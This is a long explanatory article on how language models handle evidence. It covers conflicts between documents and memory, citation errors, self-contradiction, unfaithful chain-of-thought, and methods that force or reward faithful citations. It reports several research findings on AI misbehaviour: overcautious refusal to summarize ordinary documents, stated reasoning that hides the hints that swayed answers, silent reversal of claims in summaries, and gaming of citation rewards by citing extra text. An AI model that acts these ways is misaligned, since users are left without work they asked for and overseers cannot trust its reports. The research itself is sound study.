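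The size of the alteration affected whether GPT-4o followed the document. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the drug reference gave 30 mg. It answered 30 mg after reading the reference, and 45 mg after reading a version altered to give that dose. When the altered version gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models answered from memory before seeing the same sentence. A product that drafts an answer before searching for sources may put its model in a similar position.

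Jeripity Venkata attributes Longpre and colleagues' results to their method of swapping one name in a passage. The rest of the passage still describes the original, so the passage no longer makes sense. Another possible reason is that their models had seen many of the test questions in training.

Some facts are harder to override than others. In the test where models answered first, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the least-known subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect from how often people had edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but most of the questions in that work were about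 stable facts.

These results make memory an unlikely explanation for most mismatches in recent models, although a model that follows a false document might still use its memory when the document and its memory agree. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested citations more directly. They gave 18 models questions, each with about 20 short documents, and measured what share of the necessary documents the models cited when they answered correctly. If memory were the main cause of poor citations, models should cite worse when they already know the answer. On one dataset they cited better, and on two others the effect varied from model to model.

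Models also left out evidence on questions about invented news articles, which they could not have memorized. When Llama-3.3-70B answered these questions correctly, it cited only 61% of the documents needed. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice.

### Separate processes for citing and answering

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the components that make it write a citation. They asked short questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each with a one-sentence document, and told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure.

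They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's decision to cite. They measured that decision just after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop:

D = ln p(bracket) − ln p(full stop)

score = (D after copying − D with irrelevant document)/(D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

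In a hypothetical example, D is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation into the run with the irrelevant document raises D to 0, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the activation restored half of the model's preference for citing.

The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that whether it cites depends heavily on this match. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, though one might expect a faithful citation to depend on them. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no component could produce a citation alone.

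Scaling the outputs of some model components changed the citations but left most answers intact, which is the study's best evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss identified components that promoted citing. When they multiplied these components' outputs by 1.2, the model added over 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers barely changed. Other components were necessary for citing, and multiplying their outputs by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

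Amplifying the components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require several documents, raised the share of responses that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so some of the components probably affect both answering and citing.

The study covers one small model and short factual questions. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace the components that produce the answer, so the claim that citing and answering run separately is an inference. Their relevant documents contained the name from the question, while the irrelevant ones did not. They did not swap activations using a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital, so a model that judged relevance properly might have produced similar results. The enrolment sentence in the trial report is similar to such a document, because it contains the words "trial" and "patients"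 but does not answer the question.

Components can also behave differently in other settings. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which components that favoured memory and components that favoured the document swapped roles after the conflict between memory and document changed slightly.

Other experiments support the idea that answering and citing are partly separate. Khan and Bhuyan could change which passage a model cited by copying a few words into another one, and rewarding correct answers alone did not measurably change this. Buchmann and Gurevych ranked the documents a model had read by its attention to them while it produced an answer. On questions about scientific papers and on summaries of government reports, one version of this method picked better evidence than the models' written citations for all six models tested. The models therefore had information about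 the right evidence that they did not use when writing citations.

But answering and citing can't be wholly independent processes. Across the models and tasks Buchmann and Gurevych tested, better answers tended to go with better citations (a correlation of 0.745). This may be partly because harder questions are harder both to answer and to cite evidence for.

### Finding and copying the passage

A model only has to produce one number to answer "198", and it may have found that number in any of several places, but to quote its evidence it has to pick out one passage and reproduce it token by token. If it copied each token correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-token quotation would be exact only about 67% of the time.

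Large models now copy text much more accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' test on medical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations accurately but often chose ones that did not support the whole claim.

Smaller models often find the right document but not the right words in it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two open models to follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 58.1 for choosing documents but only 6.2 for choosing the evidence within them. The order of the documents in the input also mattered, and on these questions 81.8% of citations were to the first two of five documents.

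On a set of general-knowledge questions, replacing inexact quotations with the closest matching text in the document raised Qwen3-8B's evidence score from 12.8 to 61.9. This suggests that the model had often chosen suitable passages but copied them inaccurately. However, the score for choosing documents also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0, and correcting the wording alone should not affect that score. With the other model, Gemma-3-12B, the same method lowered the evidence score on biomedical questions.

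Long documents make quoting harder. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 classify texts and quote evidence for their decisions. On three sets of short texts, at most 4.3% of responses contained no valid quotation. On long articles comparing two medical treatments, 40.3% of GPT-4's responses and 25.0% of Gemini's contained none. GPT-4 still classified 83% of these articles correctly when it did not have to quote anything. Length may not be the only reason GPT-4 failed to quote, because Elbakian and Carton used a different version of it for the longest texts.

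Elbakian and Carton also examined cases in which a model had missed evidence marked by human annotators. They removed that evidence to see whether the model needed it, and separately pointed it out to see whether the model could understand it. On four of the five datasets, the model answered correctly without the marked evidence in about half of the cases or more. They take this to mean that the text contained other usable evidence, though some of these answers could have been guesses, since there were only two or three possible labels. When removing the evidence did cause an error, pointing it out usually led to the right answer, so in those cases the model could understand the passage but had not found it.

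Models can also fail to cite all the necessary evidence when it is spread over several documents. In one of Buchmann and Gurevych's examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another dates a coup in Kinshasa to 28 March 2004. A model may answer correctly but cite only the second document, because it contains the date. On a set of such questions, even GPT-5.2 cited only 87% of the necessary documents when its answer was right, and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49%.

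When one short document was enough to answer a question, every model with more than 3 billion parameters cited it for at least 95% of its correct answers. Trouble finding the right passage is therefore a better explanation for mismatches in long documents and multi-step questions than for a wrong quotation from a short text.

### Training that overrides the source

Developers train models not to spread dangerous falsehoods, and this can interfere with reporting what a document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their main claim. A model would be expected to agree with the claim in one document and reject the claim in the other. They asked models to summarize each document and compared how often the summaries were faithful:

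gap = faithful summaries of claims the model accepts − faithful summaries of claims it rejects

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note disagreeing with it. Every model faithfully summarized a larger share of the claims it accepted than of the claims it rejected, and the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of 99.0% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it rejected.

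When summarizing documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the document's claim 46.9% of the time without saying so. Claude Sonnet did this 1.3% of the time but refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents. Readers can see a refusal, so Claude's gap greatly overstates how often it silently changed a claim.

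Tulu 3's developers released versions from successive stages of its training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see where the gap arose. The 70-billion-parameter model had a gap of 4.2 points after it was trained to imitate example responses. The gap rose to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

In an experiment with a smaller model, removing safety examples from both training stages improved faithfulness on the sensitive documents by 7.5 points. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, because the model became less faithful on factual and mathematical claims. A different change, making the preference examples favour faithful summaries of claims the model rejects, cut the gap by half. What developers reward therefore affects the gap, but safety data alone does not explain it.

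The effect also appeared with 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37–46% of the posts, but these summaries almost never reversed a claim. Most softened it, for example by writing that the author "claims" something, which some readers would consider a reasonable way to report a doubtful post. The test also had no matching posts with true claims, so it can't show how much of the unfaithfulness was due to disagreement.

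Zahraei and colleagues did not ask for quotations alongside the summaries, but the behavior they found could also make a model's answer contradict its evidence. A model given a document that links a vaccine to autism might write that the study found no link, then quote the sentence reporting one. The answer would be right about vaccines, but the quotation would contradict it. This cause probably has little to do with the trial report, because a model would have no prior belief about how many patients completed an unfamiliar trial. In Zahraei and colleagues' study, the gap was close to zero on subjects where the models held no confident belief.

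### The order of answer and evidence

A language model writes from left to right, so a quotation that follows the answer cannot influence it. If the quotation comes first, the model can base its answer on the quotation, though it may already have selected an answer while processing the document.

Elbakian and Carton tested models both answering before quoting evidence and quoting before answering. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of Gemini's answers. For GPT-4, it made a significant difference on three of the five datasets, and answering first was better on all three. On health claims, for example, GPT-4's accuracy was 83.5% when it answered first and 78.3% when it quoted first. Elbakian and Carton did not compare the quality of the quotations, so their results do not show which order produces better evidence.

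A product can also have a model write the answer and then have another program find passages to link. These links may lead to pages the model never read.

Citations added after an answer is written sometimes support it better than citations written alongside it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. Human raters found that 78% of responses with citations added later had support for every claim, compared with 69% of those with citations written alongside the answer. Results varied by dataset. With the most elaborate methods, citations added later had an F1 score of 42% on ALCE, against 21% for those written alongside the answer, but on FEVER they scored 75% against 94%. The methods differed in more than when the citations were added, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing.

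A program that adds links usually searches for passages similar to the answer, but a similar passage may not support it. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested one such method, which had an evidence score of 75.1 on general-knowledge questions but only 16.8 on biomedical ones. In the trial example, a search for text similar to "198 patients completed the trial" would probably find the completion sentence. If the model had written "Of the patients the trial enrolled, 198 finished," the same search might return the enrolment sentence instead.

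### Telling the causes apart

Suppose that a model answers "198" and quotes "The trial enrolled 212 patients." It has copied the sentence exactly, so copying is not the difficulty. A few changes would help to identify the cause:

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Change 198 to 187 throughout the report | The model still answers "198" |
| Matching words | Reword the enrolment sentence as "212 people joined the study" | The model quotes the completion sentence |
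| Difficulty finding the passage | Reduce the report to the two sentences | The model quotes the completion sentence |
| Training that overrides sources | Replace a disputed claim with one the model accepts | The answer and quotation now agree |
| Links added later | Inspect the model's output before the product processes it | The output contains no quotation or link |

The first test also requires changing any related figures. If the report also says that 14 patients did not complete the trial, that number has to become 25, or the model could use it to work out the original answer. If the model then answers "187" but still quotes the enrolment sentence, the mismatch can occur without the model relying on memory.

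Reducing the report to two sentences makes it shorter but also removes other passages that might distract the model. Replacing the removed pages with the same amount of unrelated text could separate these effects. If the model again quotes the enrolment sentence, length is part of the problem. If it quotes the completion sentence, similar passages elsewhere in the report were probably the cause.

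## In what other ways do models contradict themselves?

A model can contradict itself within one text, reject its own answer, give reasons that don't match how it reached its answer, or answer the same question differently on different occasions. Some of these inconsistencies prove that the model has stated something false, while others can occur even when every answer is true. The table gives an example of each, using the invented trial report.

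| Inconsistency | Example | Is a statement about the trial false? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one text | A summary says that 198 patients completed the trial, and later that 189 did. | Yes, at least one |
| Between producing and judging | The model answers "198", then answers "no" when asked whether 198 patients completed the trial. | Yes, one of the two answers |
| Between reasoning and answer | The model adopts a figure of 198 suggested by the user, but its explanation mentions only the report. | Not necessarily |
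| Between occasions | The model answers "198" one day and "199" the next. | Not if each answer matched the report on that day |

### Contradictions within one text

A text contradicts itself if two of its statements can't both be true. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, studied how readily models produce such pairs. They had ChatGPT describe a person or thing. Then, for each sentence in the description, they showed ChatGPT the text before it and asked for a new sentence on the same point. In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, the original sentence gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955, and the new one gave the year as 1960.

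ChatGPT contradicted itself in this way in 17.7% of its sentences. At least one sentence in each contradictory pair had to be false, and in 63.1% of the pairs both were false. A sentence picked at random from these pairs therefore had at most about an 18% chance of being true.

However, a reader of the original description would not have seen the second sentence. The 17.7% measures how unstable ChatGPT's claims were, much as repeated sampling does in hallucination detection. It doesn't measure how often a finished text contradicts itself.

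Mündler and colleagues also had a model edit out the conflicting details, which removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions. Such editing can delete true information along with false. In one example, ChatGPT had called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and the fourth in another. Fourth is correct, but the edited text gave only the release year.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for contradictions within finished texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each error it found. These are some of the results:

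| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it can't be calculated from the other two. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-5's rate is about one error per 88,000 words, the length of a novel.

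The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. Most errors were in the order of events or in details such as names, appearances and quantities. In two open models that Li and colleagues examined more closely, errors tended to occur where the model's next-word predictions were less certain.

o4-mini may have missed some contradictions, and it may have counted some deliberate ones. One of the published examples is a hospital patient whose medical record and identity card show different names. That looks like a mistake, but in a detective story it could be a clue.

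Models can also contradict themselves across a set of simple questions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations between objects in one or two dimensions and found inconsistencies even in leading models. Suppose a model says of three points on a line that A is left of B, B is left of C, and C is left of A. At least one answer is false. Reversing any one of them makes the answers consistent, but if the true order is A, B, C, only reversing the last makes them all true. The paper proposes ways to make a model's answers consistent, but reports no effective way to make them both consistent and true.

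### Producing an answer and judging it

A model may give an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but replied "False" when asked whether "7 + 8 = 15" was true or false. In the paper's tests, GPT-4's answers and judgments agreed only 76% of the time.

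When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the addition example, the answer was right. A product that discarded every answer its model later rejected would therefore lose some correct ones.

The paper also describes how to reduce the problem by training a model only on pairs of its own answers and judgments that agree. This raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, from 60% to 93%. Across six tasks, the training also improved the model's answers, its judgments or both, although the researchers had not told it which answers were correct. The model could instead have learned to approve its own mistakes, since a false answer and a judgment that accepts it also agree.

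Models can also explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

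"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model was then asked to recognize examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, write its own, and edit texts so that they did or didn't qualify as examples. The potemkin rate, the paper's measure of failure on these tasks, was 55% for recognizing examples and 40% for each of the other two.

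The 55% is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 27%. Recognizing an example is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the rate so that guessing would score 100%.

When a model defines a concept well and then misapplies it, the two answers do not always contradict each other directly, but together they reveal the mistake. Such mistakes make a good definition weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can usually complete a simple poem, and many examinations rely on that.

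Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. In a separate test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples of a concept and then judge those examples. Reasoning models such as o3-mini contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o. The published rates therefore probably overstate the problem in today's leading models.

### Stated reasoning and the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out or misdescribes what led to the answer, much as a citation is unfaithful if the model did not use the source.

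A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by several worked examples. In one version of the test, they rearranged the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, even when it was wrong. This and a similar manipulation reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

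The explanations instead gave other reasons for the biased answer. In one question, the model had to judge whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen" (the 18-yard box). With ordinary examples, the model recognized the phrase as a football term and answered correctly. When the answer to every example was (A), and (A) stood for "implausible" in this question, it wrote that the phrase was not common in football and chose (A).

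Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

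How often reasoning is unfaithful depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent in this way on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, was inconsistent on 0.04%. The same model had failed to mention three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's test.

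METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a hint took several steps to work out, models nearly always wrote those steps down. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps, but it can adopt a professor's suggestion without mentioning it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of why it preferred one option on an easy one.

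An answer can be correct even when the reasoning given for it is unfaithful, because the hint may have been right. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were both correct, but the model had not used that method.

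A reader can still use such an explanation as an argument. If each step is true and the conclusion follows, the answer is right, whatever process produced it. The explanation is much less useful when the reader can't check the steps and has to trust that the model considered the reasons it gives. For example, if a model recommends one job applicant over another and cites experience, its explanation can't rule out that the applicants' names influenced the recommendation.

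### Different answers on different occasions

Models may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family contains an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but require the same reasoning. A model attempts each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

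The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed an average of 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single attempts and 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete inability to answer.

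If Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, because 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. It actually passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families.

Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with problems in text or symbols.

The scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters answered 90.8% of the questions correctly on average, which is lower than the best models' scores. The raters had one attempt each, so their score isn't comparable to the models' scores for whole families.

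Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time on each. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with the top five's accuracy on single attempts could fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% per step, that happens once a task has 23 steps. The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task, but an agent that checks its work can sometimes correct one.

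Each question in Humanity's First Exam has one right answer that doesn't change, so if a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Many everyday questions have no single, fixed answer. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact looked at both kinds in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

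Full Fact assessed chatbots on five criteria, including consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. It found clear failures in only a handful of cases. In one of them, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Many of the answers were accurate.

Some of the more common problems arose when chatbots presented old information as current after a policy or figure had changed. A chatbot that repeated its earlier answer after such a change would be consistent but wrong. Two different answers can both be true if the facts changed between them.

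Several models also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, but many patients in England pay for them. A chatbot that answered "free" to one user and "not free" to another would appear to contradict itself, but both answers could be right if the first user lived in Scotland and the second in England.

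## What makes models give sound evidence?

Models tend to give better evidence when they select it before answering, when training rewards good citations, or when the finished answer is carefully checked. Software can also force quotations to match the source word for word. This comes closest to a guarantee, but it covers only the wording, so a model can still quote the wrong passage.

All these methods depend on what the model receives. Saxena and colleagues found that citation quality depended mainly on retrieval, whether models cited sources while writing or afterwards.

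### Choosing the evidence before the answer

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the writing of an answer into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages that bear on the question. A program looks for each one in the documents and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
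3. The model writes a sentence from each group. The passages in the group become that sentence's citation.

They tested a version that combines the last two steps against an ordinary prompt that asks for citations to whole documents. Both used Google's Gemini, and human raters judged the results:

| | Answers, ordinary prompt | Answers, evidence first | Summaries, ordinary prompt | Summaries, evidence first |
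|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | – | – |
| Time to check the evidence | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Summaries have lower support partly because the test is harder, since a few selected phrases contain less text that could support a sentence than a whole document does. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected phrases or in the next one. The model sees the text around the selected phrases as it writes, so it can use details that it doesn't cite.

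Selecting evidence before answering is slower because it calls the model several times, and if the model overlooks the sentence that answers the question in the first step, the later steps can't use it. *VeriCite* (2025) has the model draft an answer first, then check each retrieved passage separately, extract evidence and rewrite the draft, so the final answer can use a passage that the draft overlooked. *LAQuer* (2025), which traces parts of an answer back to the source, notes that selecting evidence first means this tracing needs much less computation, but the initial answer uses more tokens.

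Asking a model for its evidence before its answer may also help. Wang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *MESAQA*, asked five models health questions that each required at least two sentences from a web page. Giving the evidence first raised the F1 score for choosing the right sentences by only 1.1–3.7 points. The answers improved more, by 10–32 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them and by 3–13 when Gemini 1.5 Flash did. Two of the models have identical evidence F1 scores in the published evidence-first results, which may be a copying error.

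Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 was often more accurate when it answered before giving evidence. But their models chose between a few labels, whereas the models in the MESAQA test had to combine several sentences into an answer. Starting with the evidence may be more useful for that kind of writing.

### Forcing quotations to be exact

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present Constrained Hybrid Decoding. GopherCite used a similar restriction in 2022. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. At each step after that, a program finds every token that would continue an exact passage from the source, and adjusts the model's scores:

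new score = old score, if the token continues the passage or closes the bracket

new score = −∞, for any other token

A score of −∞ gives a token a probability of zero. Suppose the model has written "[The trial enrolled" while quoting the invented trial report. It can continue with "212" or close the bracket, but it can't write "198", because "The trial enrolled 198" doesn't appear in the report. After it closes the bracket, it can write freely again.

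The main comparison was with SEMQA, a method that asks models to put quotations in brackets but doesn't restrict what they write there. The paper's summary reports that exact extraction by existing hybrid methods fell below 40% in technical domains. That figure comes from one combination, Mistral-Nemo on medical questions, where 37.1% of SEMQA's quotations were exact. The averages across four test sets are higher:

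| Model | Exact quotations, SEMQA | Exact quotations, constrained | Expected quotation, SEMQA | Expected quotation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

The last two columns show how often the quoted text matched the reference answer exactly. These figures are low partly because one test set has free-text reference answers, which a quotation can rarely match. But the constraint did much more to make quotations exact than to make them the right ones. On questions about aviation and space with four distracting passages, it raised Mistral-Nemo's share of exact quotations from 74.7% to 98.6%, while the share that matched the reference answer fell from 29.9% to 26.0%.

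An exact quotation can also be too short to be useful. NEST, a method that copies text mainly to save time, was asked how many aircraft had flown in breach of safety rules. The correct number was 117, but NEST wrote "11" and marked the second digit as a quotation.

The constraint also doesn't prevent misleading combinations such as "[212 patients] [completed the trial]", because a model can close one quotation and open another. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still chooses the passage. The few inexact quotations seem to occur when the model produces the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which the program doesn't recognize. On long medical pages, the method took 6.0–6.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6–2.5 for SEMQA.

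### Linking each claim to a document and a passage

FullCite, a system by Yeginbergen and colleagues, requires a document identifier and a quotation after every claim. One version restricts the model's tokens to the required format and to text from the source. Another replaces inexact quotations with the most similar passage in the cited document, if the two share enough words. Both versions let the model retry invalid output up to three times. These retries may explain why the second version also improved the choice of documents on general-knowledge questions.

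When models identified evidence better, their quotations sometimes matched their claims less closely, as measured by similarity in meaning. With Qwen3-8B, both versions lowered this similarity by 4–11 points on all three question sets. With Gemma-3-12B, it mostly stayed the same or rose, by as much as 10 points.

Lower similarity between a claim and its quotation isn't necessarily a loss. A model can invent a quotation, such as "212 patients completed the trial", that matches its claim perfectly, and replacing it with real text will reduce the match. Yeginbergen and colleagues also advise caution, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together is likely to make them similar whether or not the source supports the claim.

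Requiring citations can reduce how many questions a model answers, or how many it answers correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, the model used up its retries about 40% of the time and replied that it could not answer from the documents. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, the answer score fell from 81.8 with a simple prompt to 69.5 with replaced quotations and 63.9 with restricted tokens. Yeginbergen and colleagues consider the higher score misleading because the models often omitted citations for these questions, but a user would still have received more correct answers with the simple prompt. On short factual questions in the same set, the score rose from 42.2 to about 52 with either method.

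### Rewarding good citations

Training can reward a model for citing text that its statement depends on. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test a citation by removing the cited text and, separately, by keeping only that text. They add the drop in the statement's probability in the first test to the change in the second. The probability with the full document cancels out, which leaves

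reward = ln p(statement | cited text only) − ln p(statement | everything except the cited text)

These are invented probabilities for the statement "198 patients completed the trial":

| Cited sentence | Probability with only that sentence | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.88 | 0.09 | 2.28 |
| Enrolment | 0.05 | 0.88 | −2.87 |

The reward is higher for citing the completion sentence, and it doesn't require a human label. Like other tests that remove text, it works less well when the model can produce the figure without the report. If the figure appears twice in the report, the reward is higher for citing both copies than for citing one.

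Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and chose the one with the highest reward, which raised the model's average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the chosen citations raised the score to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. The training barely affected the correctness of the answers (69.6 before and 69.8 after).

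The model could also raise its reward by citing more text. The researchers prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training examples, so that length no longer distinguished the better ones. Without this correction, citation precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens.

For search agents, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines rewards for the answer and the evidence:

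reward = 1 − α + αc, if the answer is right

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

Here c is a score for the evidence, divided by the highest score among the attempts at the same question, and α sets how much the evidence matters. A right answer with poor evidence therefore earns less than one with good evidence. The agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were trained without this distinction, and their citations were no more faithful than the base model's. But c is relative, so the best of several poor attempts still earns full credit.

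### Rewarding abstention

Other training scores a model higher for admitting that it doesn't know than for giving a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 1 point.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that this reward can make a model abstain too much. The training compares several attempts at the same question. Early on, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups abstaining always gets a higher reward, so the model may stop trying before it learns to answer, which they call the "abstention trap". KARL rewards abstention only if every attempted answer in the group is wrong, and otherwise penalizes it as much as a wrong answer. A first stage of training also uses a simple right-or-wrong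 reward for some questions, to encourage the model to answer.

Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B. Wei and colleagues' results here are averages over four question sets with retrieved documents, and KARL's are for questions from Natural Questions (NQ) answered from memory:

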